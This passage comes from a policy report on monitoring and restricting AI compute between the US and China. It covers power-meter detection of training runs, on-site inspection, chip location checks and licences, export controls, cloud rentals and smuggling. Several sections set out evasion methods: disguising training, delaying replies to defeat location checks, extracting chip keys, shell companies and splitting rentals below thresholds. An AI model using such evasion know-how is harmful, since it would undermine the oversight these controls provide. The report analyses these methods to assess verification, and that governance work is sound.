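Larger runs are easier to catch because they need more sites, and finding any one of them exposes the scheme. For comparison, the US workplace safety agency makes about 30,000 inspections a year. Parshall chose a run length of two years because, under a MIRI-style treaty, better hardware and methods would overtake any longer run.

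By these figures, with 2,600 inspections a year, the developer of a hidden 10²⁶ run would have an even chance of escaping detection for about five and a half months and a 22% chance of escaping it for a year. This assumes that inspectors recognize a hidden group whenever they visit one and that they can enter any building they choose, which a rival's inspectors can't do without an agreement. A secret state project might stay hidden until someone talked or a satellite analyst noticed the construction.

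Distributed training could eventually make physical searches much less useful. Startups have already trained models with up to 10 billion parameters on computers spread across continents, and *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) raises the possibility that frontier training runs will become physically undetectable within a decade if the technique keeps scaling. But those models are small by frontier standards, and each extra site adds technicians, electricians and landlords who might report it.

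### Telling training from other work

As at Horinger, satellite images can't show what a data center's chips are doing, because a site that serves millions of people needs the same buildings, chips and cooling as one that trains a model. Outsiders may also be unsure who is using the site. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* estimates that the site has 237 megawatts of power for its computers and 199,000 H100-equivalents of compute, but labels its listing of Google DeepMind as the user "speculative".

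A power meter could help outsiders detect AI training at a data centre. During conventional training, the chips compute together and then pause to exchange results, usually about once a second, so the power draw rises and falls in a steady rhythm. Answering users' requests produces no such rhythm, because the mix of requests keeps changing. Kimpson, Baker and Graham's *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) presents a way to follow the rhythm even when it drifts. In the paper's simulations, a meter outside the operator's control detected at least 96% of unconcealed training runs within five minutes, with a false-alarm rate of 1%.

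They also tested eight ways to disguise a training run. The only one that worked was to vary the amount of work in each step drastically. This hid training in up to 73% of the five-minute periods, but over a full day the meter still caught at least 87% of the disguised runs. In small experiments, the operator also needed 93% to 267% more compute to train an equally good model this way.

These results are encouraging, but nobody has yet confirmed them at a real facility with many chips. Other workloads with a similar cycle could set off false alarms. The method might also do worse on reinforcement learning, in which the model spends much of its training time generating answers, as it does when serving users. A rival would also need either an agreement or an agent willing to take the risk to attach a meter to the power cable of a Chinese data center.

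### Judging what a model can do

An AI model can gain a dangerous ability without any visible change to the developer's buildings or power lines. *The Hidden AI Frontier* (Delaney and Acharya, 2025) points out that in August 2025 OpenAI had a model that could perform at gold-medal level in the world's most prestigious mathematics competition but did not plan to release it for months. Outsiders knew about it only because the company had announced the result. ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment* considers a future in which a very powerful Chinese model stays inside laboratories and ministries, and everyone else hears only rumors.

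Outsiders can test a model once its developer publishes the weights, as American officials did with DeepSeek V4 Pro, but by then it is too late to stop the training run. A developer that had begun an intelligence recursion would also have good reasons not to publish the result.

This leaves spies, leaks, intercepted messages and whistleblowers. American companies may be especially exposed. The Washington Times (2025) reported that the consulting firm Gladstone AI concluded from interviews with researchers, executives and intelligence officers that China has "almost certainly" penetrated every frontier lab. Gladstone's report, *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), adds that other powers have probably done so. Both claims rest on interviewees' judgments rather than proven cases.

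Human sources may become more important as AI improves. *Espionage in Our AI Future* (2026), an article in a CIA journal, argues that AI will make technical collection cheap but will also flood intelligence services with disinformation and noise. A well-placed researcher could explain what a model can do and what its developers plan to try next. But a government would have trouble checking the researcher's account, so it might be reluctant to attack a data center on that basis.

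### Can rivals see enough to deter each other?

MAIM depends on each side noticing a dangerous project in time to sabotage it. Jason Ross Arnold, a political scientist, doubts that they can. In *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025), he argues that spies and satellites would concentrate on chips, data centers and compute, while the decisive advance might come from a new algorithm, a new model architecture or a way of learning from less data. His example is DeepSeek's R1 model of January 2025, which the company built with much less infrastructure than comparable American models needed. DeepSeek's rise caught many national security officials off guard, as The Washington Times also reported.

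Arnold adds that a breakthrough might come too quickly for intelligence services to confirm it, and that many laboratories at many sites could be working toward one. Spying can also make matters worse. Agents who find out how far a rival has come may also learn how to catch up, and a rival that fears sabotage has a motive to spread false information about its progress. Arnold thinks Chinese laboratories are harder for Washington to infiltrate than American ones are for Beijing, although China's open models partly offset this.

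False alarms and missed threats could both be disastrous. If American analysts see China stockpiling advanced chips for a nationwide cloud service and mistake this for a race to superintelligence, the United States might sabotage a harmless project and provoke retaliation. If the analysts miss a new model architecture, China could gain a decisive advantage before anyone responds. A government that fears missing a threat more than acting on a false alarm will be tempted to act on weak evidence.

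Hendrycks and Khoja accept that poor visibility and sudden breakthroughs make conflict more likely, but argue that these dangers come from the race to build superintelligence and would exist even if nobody had proposed MAIM. Without cooperation, they argue, frightened states would escalate early or by mistake anyway. They see deterrence as a way to get better information, because the threat of sabotage gives states a strong reason to accept verification, which they otherwise wouldn't rush to do.

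This answers the charge that MAIM creates the problem, but it does not show that MAIM can work despite it. A race can continue when neither side sees the other's work clearly, but a threat to sabotage only dangerous projects requires a state to know which projects are dangerous. The evidence on detection supports Arnold more for some projects than for others. A state would almost certainly notice a rival building a 500-megawatt data center, and it could reasonably suspect that the owner meant to train a large model there. It would be much less likely to notice that researchers at an existing site had found a much better algorithm. If intelligence recursion takes place on chips that a company already uses for ordinary work, satellites will be of little help, and the monitoring Hendrycks and Khoja hope for will depend on spies or on inspectors whom the rival has agreed to admit.

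### Inspection without giving away secrets

States faced this difficulty when they negotiated a ban on nuclear tests. In early 1963 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev offered three on-site inspections a year, while Washington wanted seven. Inspectors were necessary because seismologists could not always distinguish an underground test from an earthquake. Daley (2026) points out in *Proving the Negative* that both numbers were political judgments about how much doubt a government could accept, not the results of a technical calculation. The talks on a complete ban failed, and the treaty signed that year left out underground tests, which required the most intrusive inspections.

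Daley's main lesson, drawn from work by Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, is that evidence that reassures one side can also expose the other's secrets. Coe and Vaynman found that states often reject arms control because inspections would reveal weaknesses that an enemy could exploit. Similarly, an inspector who examines an AI project's training records closely enough to rule out cheating may learn how to train a better model. If the operator hides more, the inspector can be less sure that it isn't cheating.

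Better technology may not solve this because, in Daley's view, improving one part of verification can cause trouble in another. If inspectors get software that extracts more from the same power readings, they can catch more undeclared training, but they may also learn more about the operator's methods. The operator then wants to give them less data, while politicians who oppose the agreement can use the remaining doubt to demand more.

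Daley therefore looks at a modest bargain in which the United States and China would declare large training runs in advance without limiting them. Operators would keep tamper-evident records, and a joint body would compare these with chip inventories and request access if something looked wrong. Each side would gain warning of what the other was doing. However, Daley expects the bargain to fail if the leading country thinks its advantage could become permanent, since it would then have little reason to give warning.

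Several proposals try to let inspectors check an AI project while learning little else about it. Kimpson and colleagues' meter measures only a facility's total power, which reveals much less than access to the chips would. An inspector can also repeat parts of a declared computation and compare the results with the operator's records, or use cryptographic methods to check what ran without seeing the model. Reports from the chips about their location or use could supplement these checks.

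MIRI's *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses* proposes adding barriers to an existing data center so that almost no information can secretly enter or leave. The barriers wouldn't have to be perfect, because at a leak of five kilobits a second, copying a model with 70 billion parameters would take over three years, and the connection would be too slow to be useful for joining a conventional training run elsewhere. As a last resort, Koopmanschap and Barten suggest switching the chips off and checking that they stay off, which requires no knowledge of any model.

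All these methods apply to sites that inspectors already know about. Koopmanschap and Barten compare eight proposals, seven of which include on-site inspectors, and find that the proposals as a group give less attention to locating undeclared sites. A complete chip inventory would reduce this problem over time. If inspectors tracked every new chip from the factory onward, they would only have to find chips hidden before the agreement began.

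### What monitoring achieves alone

Monitoring can change what governments do, though it does not stop a training run. A state that can see its rival's data centers has less reason to assume the worst, and one that gets early warning has time to negotiate or speed up its own work. Every harsher measure also depends on such information. Export officials have to know where chips end up, saboteurs have to know which computers are running the project, and military planners have to know which sites to strike.

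Whether monitoring discourages a rival depends on the penalty for getting caught. In Parshall's simple model, cheating is worthwhile whenever the chance of being caught is below *G* / (*G* + *L*), where *G* is the gain from a hidden project that succeeds and *L* is the penalty for one that gets caught. A government that values superintelligence at nine times the penalty would go ahead unless that chance was at least 90%. If there is no penalty, the threshold is 100%, and even very good monitoring won't discourage anyone.

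## Limits built into AI chips

A hardware-enabled mechanism is a feature built into a chip or its firmware (the basic software that controls the chip) that reports on or limits the chip's use. The mildest mechanisms would add to the information that satellites and spies collect. The harshest would also penalize owners by stopping their chips from running, which would lose them money and time.

| Mechanism | Effect on the chip | Status in December 2026 |
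|---|---|---|
| Location verification | Runs normally, but shows roughly where it is | In use on some Nvidia chips |
| Usage records | Runs normally, but shows how much it has computed | Proposed |
| Limits on linking | Runs only in small groups | Proposed |
| Expiring license | Stops unless someone renews the license | Designed on paper |
| Remote disabling | Stops on command | Proposed, and Nvidia rejects it |

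### Locating a chip by signal timing

GPS is an unreliable way to locate a chip because its signals often can't get through the walls of a data center, as AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* points out, and are easy to fake. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, puts the cost of faking them at about $200.

Most proposals rely on signal timing instead. A landmark, which is a server at a known location, sends the chip a random number. The chip signs the number with a secret key that its manufacturer stored in it, and returns the result. The signature shows which chip replied, and the delay gives the chip's maximum distance from the landmark, because no signal can travel faster than light.

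A signal in optical fiber covers about 200,000 kilometers a second, or 200 kilometers per millisecond, according to IETF (2026), the body that sets internet standards. Because the signal has to go out and back, each millisecond of delay allows at most 100 kilometers of distance. If a landmark in Singapore gets a reply after 12 milliseconds, the chip is no more than 1,200 kilometers away. Hainan Island, the nearest large piece of Chinese territory, is almost 2,000 kilometers from Singapore. The chip could therefore be in Malaysia or Indonesia, but it can't be on Hainan or the Chinese mainland.

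Real cables bend and routers add delay, so the chip is usually much closer than the limit. Extra delay only makes a chip look farther away, so its owner can't fake a nearby location by sending traffic through another country. But the owner can make the test useless by delaying replies. A 40-millisecond reply would be consistent with a chip in Singapore or in Shanghai, and a regulator would have to investigate. A well-equipped cheat might also use a radio or laser link, since signals travel about 50% faster through air than through glass. In the Singapore example, this would raise the limit to 1,800 kilometers, still short of Hainan. There is no such margin near a border. Taiwan is about 130 kilometers from the mainland at the narrowest point, and light in fiber makes that round trip in 1.3 milliseconds.

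An unsigned technical plan, also called *Location Verification for AI Chips*, therefore calls for especially dense landmarks around Taiwan. It would have each landmark measure the delay about 20 times, keep the shortest result and combine it with results from other landmarks. The plan cites an experiment in Europe that located computers to within 100 kilometers using 80 landmarks. CSET puts the accuracy at about 20 miles at best, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). That accuracy is enough to identify a country in most cases, but not to tell neighboring data centers apart.

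The method is cheap. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) estimates that the firmware would cost less than $1 million to develop and the landmarks $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year to run. The paper reports that a rudimentary version already works on Nvidia's H100. The method would also detect dummy servers, which can fool human inspectors, because a dummy can't sign a message. In 2026 American prosecutors accused three men linked to the server maker Super Micro of showing inspectors dummy servers with copied serial numbers in place of machines they had shipped to China. However, real chips can't sign messages while they are in transit or in storage, so the method reveals nothing about them during that time.

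The main technical weakness is that someone could extract the key from a chip in Shenzhen and load it onto a computer in Singapore, which would then pass the location test in the chip's place. In *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, Tee and Happel propose identifying each chip by its physical quirks, which are harder to copy than a key. Their method recognized up to 100% of chips in small-scale tests.

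### Recording and limiting what chips do

A chip could also record how much computing it does. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes trustworthy, privacy-preserving measurements of the size of a computation or the hours a chip ran. Inspectors would learn little from one chip's record. By Parshall's figures, a thousand H100s would reach 10²⁵ operations, the limit in one of the proposed agreements, in about five months without any one chip doing anything unusual. Inspectors would need the records of all the chips in a project, and even then a high total could come from serving customers.

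Limits on linking chips together would be the first mechanism to prevent some uses of the chips. The research organization RAND has proposed a "fixed set" design, which *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) describes as a network restriction that keeps chips from forming large clusters. A company could use small groups of these chips to answer customers' questions but couldn't combine thousands of them for conventional frontier training. Distributed training would weaken the restriction if the groups could still exchange occasional updates over ordinary connections. The same work describes a more ambitious proposal, flexible hardware-enabled mechanisms, which are programmable devices that could enforce many rules and block any computation that broke them.

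### Licenses that run out

Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, proposes a chip that stops working unless it keeps receiving permission to run. Petrie explains that a remote signal to turn the chip off would not work against an uncooperative owner, who could disconnect the chip from the internet and shield it from radio signals.

When the chip powers on, it has no permission to compute. It generates a random number, which the owner passes to a licensing authority. If the authority approves, it signs the number to create a license. The chip checks the signature and adds a set amount to its allowance. Each operation uses up some of that allowance, and when none is left the chip stops. The owner can't reuse an old license because the chip generates a new random number each time. The license could arrive on a storage device, so the chip never has to be online.

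The authority disables a chip by declining to issue its next license. The chip then stops once it has used up its remaining allowance. Petrie suggests licenses that last for days, so that a network failure doesn't shut down legitimate users. A government trying to interrupt an intelligence recursion might want them to last only hours. Regulators could combine licenses with location checks. IAPS describes "region locking", in which a chip shuts down or communicates more slowly if it can't prove where it is.

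Existing chips could get a basic version sooner. Petrie (2024), in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls*, estimates that a firmware update could add licensing within a year to chips that already have certain common security features. But this version is vulnerable to physical attack and, according to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, very unlikely to withstand an attack by a state. Security cameras around the chips might help, but installing them would require permission to enter the site.

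Petrie's later design tries to solve this by putting thousands of independent locks in every chip, each controlling a small but essential function. Each lock needs fewer than 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 locks would take up about 0.5% of an H100. An attacker would have to defeat most of the locks without damaging the circuits around them. No one has yet built such a chip.

### Congress, Nvidia and Beijing

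American law does not yet require any of these mechanisms. The Chip Security Act, introduced in May 2025, would first require location verification for advanced chips sold abroad. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it by 42 votes to 0 in March 2026. Legis1, a site that tracks legislation, reports that the Commerce Department would have 180 days from enactment to implement the requirement. Within a year, the department would also have to assess whether chips need further security mechanisms, and a future administration could use that assessment to propose licenses.

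As drafted, the bill would accept facility inspections, company statements or signal timing as a way to track chips, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). If the final rules also accept a company's statement, the law may do much less against smuggling than its supporters expect.

Congressional leaders have agreed to add the bill to the annual defense bill, along with two others. The AI Overwatch Act would ban sales of Nvidia's Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months, and the MATCH Act covers chipmaking equipment. Senate Banking Committee chairman Tim Scott, the last lawmaker whose approval they needed, agreed on December 3, 2026 (Faisal, 2026, *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*). Congress had not yet passed the package, but it has passed a defense bill every year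 for more than half a century.

Nvidia accepts location software but not off-switches. The dispute over off-switches became public in July 2025, when China's internet regulator summoned the company to explain alleged backdoors, or hidden ways into a device, in the H20, a chip Nvidia designed for the Chinese market. The regulator cited American calls for tracking features in exported chips but published no evidence of a backdoor in the H20. Nvidia responded that its chips "do not and should not have kill switches and backdoors", which it said would give hackers a way in (Export Compliance Daily, 2025).

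The industry has been less consistent about tracking. In March 2026, the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible." But Newsroom America reported that Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, said Nvidia staff had told him privately, "yeah, of course we can do this." Nvidia did not comment on his account.

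Nvidia went further in public on November 30, 2026, when it announced that it would require its Fleet Intelligence software for cloud providers outside the United States that specialize in renting out AI chips. The software lets customers verify the identity and location of their chips for US government audits. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026) reports that it uses server data as well as signal delay. The software covers more than 100,000 chips, compared with roughly 20 million frontier AI chips worldwide. Voltgrid News notes that Nvidia has not said when the requirement starts or what happens to a provider that refuses. The software relies on signed reports that work only on Nvidia's two newest generations of chips.

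Beijing also denounced all three American bills in July 2026 as a threat to global supply chains (Chow 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*).

### If someone else gets the switch

Nvidia's security argument is much stronger against licenses than against location checks. Anyone who stole the authority's signing keys could unlock every chip that accepted them. An attacker who destroyed all copies of the keys could permanently disable those chips, along with any banks, hospitals or government services that depended on the chips.

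Petrie recommends keeping encrypted backups in several places, requiring several independent parties to sign each license, and using different keys for different batches of chips. These precautions partly conflict. Each backup is another copy that could be stolen, and requiring more signers makes it easier for one of them, or someone who has hacked it, to hold up everyone's licenses. Separate keys for each batch help with both problems by limiting how many chips a single theft or deletion can affect.

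If every chip needed a license, the United States would have the most to lose from such an attack because it has most of the world's AI compute. Washington could require licenses only for exported chips, but that would give smugglers a good reason to buy chips meant for the American market.

Supporters of location checks say the checks create no comparable danger. CAIS Action Fund, a group campaigning for the Chip Security Act, argues that a software update would add no new hardware vulnerabilities, because modern chips can already prove their identity to a distant server. This argument covers only hardware, and new software can have flaws of its own. But a flaw in a system that can only report a location would do far less damage than one in a system that can stop the chip. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) describes a chip that could report even less, by proving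 it was in a permitted area without revealing where.

Better security would not reassure a Chinese buyer, who has less to fear from hackers than from the US government using the switch as intended. Shared control of the keys under a treaty could help, but the two governments would first have to agree on what the chips are allowed to do.

### Against a determined state

China already has a large stock of chips without such limits, including smuggled ones. A firmware update could add licenses to some of them, but their owners would have no reason to install it. If the computing power of new chips keeps growing 2.5-fold a year, chips made before a new rule took effect would provide about 40% of the world's AI compute after one year and 16% after two. China's older chips, however, will become less important to it only as fast as it obtains newer ones.

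If the newer chips had locks, Chinese engineers could study them for as long as they liked. Petrie designed the locks mainly to stop a secret billion-dollar project without state backing, and considers a state harder to stop. The circuits on advanced chips are too fine for most common editing tools, and an attacker would have to make thousands of precise changes to every chip. A state would probably look instead for a single flaw that opened all the locks at once. To prevent this, Petrie proposes using several different kinds of lock in each chip, which is sensible but untested.

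Chinese developers can also avoid the mechanisms. Huawei's chips will contain no American locks, although Huawei makes far too few to replace Nvidia's. A developer can also rent chips in Malaysia, which would pass every location check because location data shows where a chip is but not who is using it.

Other countries might switch suppliers too. NBC News reported that some industry groups feared the Chip Security Act would hurt American sales abroad. CAIS Action Fund argues instead that broad bans push buyers toward Chinese chips, and that Washington could safely approve more exports if it knew where the chips were. This argument is persuasive for location checks, which place little burden on an honest buyer. It is less persuasive for licenses, because even a friendly government may not want another country to be able to shut down its data centers. Huawei has few chips to offer such buyers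 for now, but a license requirement would give it a strong sales argument once it has more.

Location checks would therefore make smuggling slower and more expensive, which would delay a Chinese project but not halt it. Licenses could do more, but only on chips that China agreed to buy. Nvidia has told investors to expect no revenue from China, Faisal reports, and has stopped selling the H200, the most advanced chip that Washington still allows there case by case. If sales resumed under licenses, Washington could later disable those chips. But a Chinese government trying to build superintelligence would be unlikely to train it on chips that the United States could disable within days. It could use the licensed chips to serve ordinary customers and move its unrestricted ones to the project.

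## Withholding chips and cloud computing

A government that doesn't trust a rival with its chips, even locked ones, can refuse to supply them. This works only while the rival can't get equivalent chips elsewhere. China mostly can't, because companies in the United States or its partner countries lead at nearly every step of making AI chips.

### The supply chain

| Step | Leading firms | Where they are based | China's main alternatives |
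|---|---|---|---|
| Chip design | Nvidia, AMD, Google | United States | Huawei |
| Lithography machines | ASML | Netherlands | SMEE, with much older technology |
| Fabrication | TSMC | Taiwan | SMIC |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron | South Korea, United States | CXMT |
| Packaging and server assembly | TSMC, Foxconn, Super Micro | Taiwan, United States | Many firms |
| Cloud services | Amazon, Microsoft, Google | United States | Alibaba, Huawei, Tencent |

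A designer such as Nvidia sends its plans to a fabricator, usually TSMC, which uses lithography machines to print the circuits onto silicon with patterns of light. Only ASML sells machines that use extreme ultraviolet light, which can print the finest patterns in one pass, and the Dutch government has never let it sell one to China. The Chinese fabricator SMIC therefore has to print such patterns in several passes on older machines, which takes longer and spoils more chips. After the chips are printed, packagers mount the processor beside its memory, other firms build the servers, and cloud companies rent them out.

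Much chip production happens outside the United States, but the US government claims authority over some of it. Under its foreign direct product rule, an advanced chip made abroad with American technology can need a US license. TSMC therefore can't freely sell such chips to Chinese customers, even though it makes them in Taiwan.

In 2022 the US government restricted several steps in the chip supply chain at once. The think tank Brookings describes cascading restrictions that cut China off from high-end chips, then from the tools to make them, and finally from the components to build those tools. Each restriction blocks a way around the one before it. A ban on chips can hurt a developer within months, while a ban on components may take years to matter because existing chipmaking tools keep running.

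### An offer that Beijing mostly declined

US policy has changed direction. On December 8, 2025, President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell its H200 chip to approved Chinese customers if the US government received 25% of the revenue. The H200 is less advanced than Nvidia's Blackwell chips. But according to *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (Tang and Tran, 2026), it is about six times as powerful as the H20, previously the best chip that China could legally buy.

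The licensing rule took effect on January 15, 2026. The chips must go through an American laboratory for testing, and *US Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy for Exports* (2026) explains that the government would presumably collect its 25% as a tariff when they enter the country. Officials review applications case by case. Total shipments to China may not exceed half of what American customers receive, and buyers must disclose who will use the chips remotely. Tang and Tran doubt that anyone can check who uses the chips once they are in China, because the buyer can pass them on or hide the real user behind a shell company.

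Some researchers expected these terms to let China buy almost a million H200s, more than twice the number of comparable chips Chinese factories would make in 2026. Grunewald (2026) estimates in *What’s going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* that only about 40,000 had arrived by November. Beijing was partly responsible. Tang and Tran cite reports that it approved imports selectively, told companies to avoid foreign chips unless strictly necessary, and sometimes required them to buy Chinese chips as well. China could also be choosy because its companies were renting better chips abroad.

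### The gap in the export controls

Remote access means using chips in another country through a cloud service, without owning or importing them. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs American export controls, concluded in 2009 that supplying computing power this way was not an export. It confirmed that view in 2014, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A Chinese company that couldn't buy a Blackwell chip could therefore rent one legally.

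Many Chinese companies have rented advanced chips in other countries. Tan (2026), in *The Geopolitical Debates Over Controlling Cloud Compute*, describes a Shanghai start-up, INF Tech, that used about 2,300 Blackwell chips in an Indonesian data center. Tencent signed a $1.2 billion deal with a Japanese provider for 15,000 Blackwell B200s. Alibaba and ByteDance seem to have trained their most advanced models mainly on rented chips in Southeast Asia. Chinese companies could also legally rent chips in the United States, but Tan thinks they preferred other countries because the US government can collect intelligence more easily on its own soil.

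The rule that took effect on November 19, 2026 closes part of this gap. It requires a license to supply advanced chips to any data center that the supplier knows will provide "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China or certain other countries. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) notes that the rule also covers chips already abroad if their owner later rents them to such customers.

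The rule defines "significant" as more than 12 million units of total processing performance, which is a chip's speed in trillions of operations a second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 performs about 989 trillion 16-bit operations a second, so it scores about 15,800. The threshold is therefore about 760 H100s or 330 B200s. INF Tech's rental would be about seven times the threshold, and Tencent's about 45 times. Data centers that already serve Chinese customers above the threshold have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to obtain a license.

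Exporters also need licenses to ship advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, which the rule classes as unusually likely to pass chips on. Companies with American headquarters are exempt from this second requirement if they file monthly reports, according to *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026). Stan also notes an exemption for the recommendation systems of online shops and social media companies. This could become a loophole, since chips that run a recommendation system during the day can also be used to train a model at night.

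The rule attaches conditions to exported chips, so it does little to control chips that never left the United States. The Remote Access Security Act would cover those too, by letting BIS regulate remote access itself. The House passed it 369 to 22 on January 12, 2026 (Crowell & Moring, *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026)), but it still needs to pass the Senate. IAPS's *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)* warns that the Senate version defines cloud services too narrowly. A milder bill from June 2026, the Cloud Security Act, would let providers voluntarily report suspected misuse to the Commerce Department (*US Cloud Bill Targets China AI Loophole* (2026)).

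Closing the gap would remove one way to monitor Chinese developers. American law lets the government collect information about foreigners from American cloud providers, so a Chinese developer that rents from one may reveal something about its work. Tan considers the value of this intelligence an open question. It is probably modest if Chinese developers do their most sensitive work elsewhere, as Tan's account of their preferences suggests.

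### Cutting off a customer

A cloud provider has more control over its chips than an exporter does because it never hands them over. It already measures each customer's use for billing. If it suspends an account, the customer's programs stop and the provider can assign the chips to another customer. A government can therefore end a legal rental within hours if the provider cooperates, but it can't recall a chip that is already in Shenzhen.

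The provider first has to identify the customer. A know-your-customer check starts with a company's registration, address, bank and directors. Because the November rule depends on the location of the ultimate parent, the provider also has to trace ownership through every holding company. *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D5 and Macau Headquartered* (Wise, 2026) advises exporters to do the same for chip sales, since those license requirements apply to a Chinese-headquartered company wherever it operates.

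An intermediary can defeat the check at each stage. A shell company can sign the contract while hiding its owner, and a virtual private network can make a user in Shanghai appear to be in Singapore. A genuine business may also rent the chips and sublet them, so the original provider never deals with the final user.

The Singapore company Megaspeed shows how hard it can be to decide whether a company counts as Chinese. Grunewald reports that Megaspeed rented Nvidia chips in Southeast Asia to Alibaba and other Chinese companies. Reporters who visited its Singapore office in 2025 found two employees and heard that most of its directors were based in China. Alibaba had reportedly lent it money and taken its Malaysian business as collateral. But such rentals were generally legal as long as neither Megaspeed nor its ultimate parent was headquartered in China.

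A customer can also stay below the threshold by spreading its work across data centers. If it rented the equivalent of just under 760 H100s at each of 100 unconnected data centers, it would have about 76,000 in total, nearly as many as Huawei's site at Horinger. The November rule counts linked data centers together, but an operator may not know that its customer has linked the site to those of other companies. The customer would still have to make distributed training work at that scale and keep the 100 suppliers from sharing information about its rentals.

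Experts consulted by Tang and Tran suggested that if a developer could split a sensitive job across ten clusters, regulators might need to set the threshold ten times lower. Providers would then have to look for accounts that start work at the same time or share a payment source. Tang and Tran warn that this would mostly expose researchers, start-ups and other lawful users to closer monitoring. A lower threshold would also give providers many more customers to check, and BIS already struggles to enforce the hardware rules.

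### Smuggling

Smugglers use similar intermediaries. A little-known company in Southeast Asia orders servers, supposedly for its own data center, and sends some on to China. Grunewald notes that such companies often order far more chips than their business could need. A Bangkok firm reportedly received about $2.5 billion of Super Micro servers, which would have needed over 100 megawatts of data center capacity in a country that has only a few hundred. The seller could have noticed the problem by comparing the order with the local electricity supply.

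Megaspeed is also suspected of smuggling chips, which it denies. It had reportedly imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips by November 2025, more than three times the number of H200s that have reached China under license. Nvidia's audit in late 2025 found about 86,000 of Megaspeed's chips. Nvidia later said it had identified "substantially" all of them after visiting more warehouses. The US Justice Department is leading a criminal investigation, according to Evertiq's *US confirms criminal export control investigation into Megaspeed* (2026). Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned in November 2026 amid scrutiny of his ties to a former Megaspeed executive, days before Commerce issued the remote-access rule (ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026)).

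Some buyers do little to disguise their purchases. C4ADS (2026), a nonprofit that investigates illicit networks, used government, trade and corporate records to trace three likely routes for restricted chips. In one, Chinese universities and research institutes acquire the chips directly. Yang (2026), in *Blacklisted Chinese universities procured Nvidia chips, records show*, reports that the buyers include universities on an American blacklist.

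Penalties are small compared with the trade. Fortune (2026) counted nearly $420 million in American penalties and forfeitures over 12 months for smuggling semiconductor technology to China. Of that, $252 million came from a single case over chipmaking equipment sent by Applied Materials, not AI chips. Megaspeed alone spent at least $4.6 billion on Nvidia servers.

Smuggling chips and renting them through foreign clouds are partly interchangeable ways around the controls. Tang and Tran expect that if Washington restricts renting, some customers will turn to smuggled chips, and that if China can import more chips legally, demand for foreign clouds may fall. The November rule could therefore reduce rentals by more than it reduces China's total supply of computing power. But smuggled chips need a building, electricity and repairs inside China, so the switch would take time.

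### An order to one American company

The U.S. government can act much faster against a company subject to U.S. law. On June 12, 2026, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter requiring a license before any export or transfer of its Mythos and Fable models. The order covered every foreign person anywhere, including Anthropic's foreign employees, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). The department used an "is-informed" letter, which imposes a license requirement on a particular company without a new law or general regulation.

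Anthropic withdrew its two most advanced models because of one letter and restored them 19 days later, on July 1, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026). By contrast, the rule on renting controlled chips abroad came more than four years after the first major chip controls.

The order succeeded because Anthropic is an American company that obeys American law. Washington can't send such a letter to DeepSeek, although Beijing could. The order also restricted access to finished models, while Anthropic kept the weights and the chips. An order to stop training would have needed some way to check that training had stopped.

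### What denial has achieved

The controls have left China seriously short of AI compute. According to Epoch AI, it has about a seventh as much as the United States. Grunewald calculates that smuggled and rented chips probably make up almost half of China's total. The controls have had less effect on Chinese models, which trail US models by about seven months on average.

A rough calculation helps explain why a sevenfold shortage of compute need not put China many years behind. *Global Compute and National Security* (2025), from the Washington think tank CNAS, reports that the compute needed to train a model of a given ability halves every eight months as methods improve. At that rate, a project with one-seventh of its rival's compute can match the rival's present model in about 22 months (solving 2^(*t*/8) = 7 for *t*), even if it never gets another chip. If its compute also grows 2.5-fold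 a year, as the world's supply of new chips has, it needs only about 12 months.

The measured gap is even shorter. Chinese developers can learn from published methods and distillation, and a country's share of compute is a poor guide to how much its best laboratory puts into one training run. The calculation also treats compute as the only obstacle. Even so, it suggests that a constant shortage produces a roughly constant lag. Denial would halt a project only if it kept the project's compute below what its goal requires, and that requirement keeps falling.

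Judging by the same figures, if stricter enforcement took away half of Chinese developers' compute, they would fall a further four to eight months behind, depending on how fast the remainder grew. Even perfect enforcement wouldn't achieve this at once. Providers can cut off access to rented chips, but the smuggled ones are already in China and will keep working for years.

Nobody can observe how Chinese AI would have developed without the controls, so it is hard to prove how much of the present gap they caused. Changes in the gap over time provide little evidence either. DeepSeek's R1 matched OpenAI's o1 a little more than four months after o1's release, while CAISI put DeepSeek V4 Pro eight months behind in April 2026. The first figure compares two release dates and the second comes from a government evaluation, so they don't show that the gap doubled.

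### Does denial build up the rival's industry?

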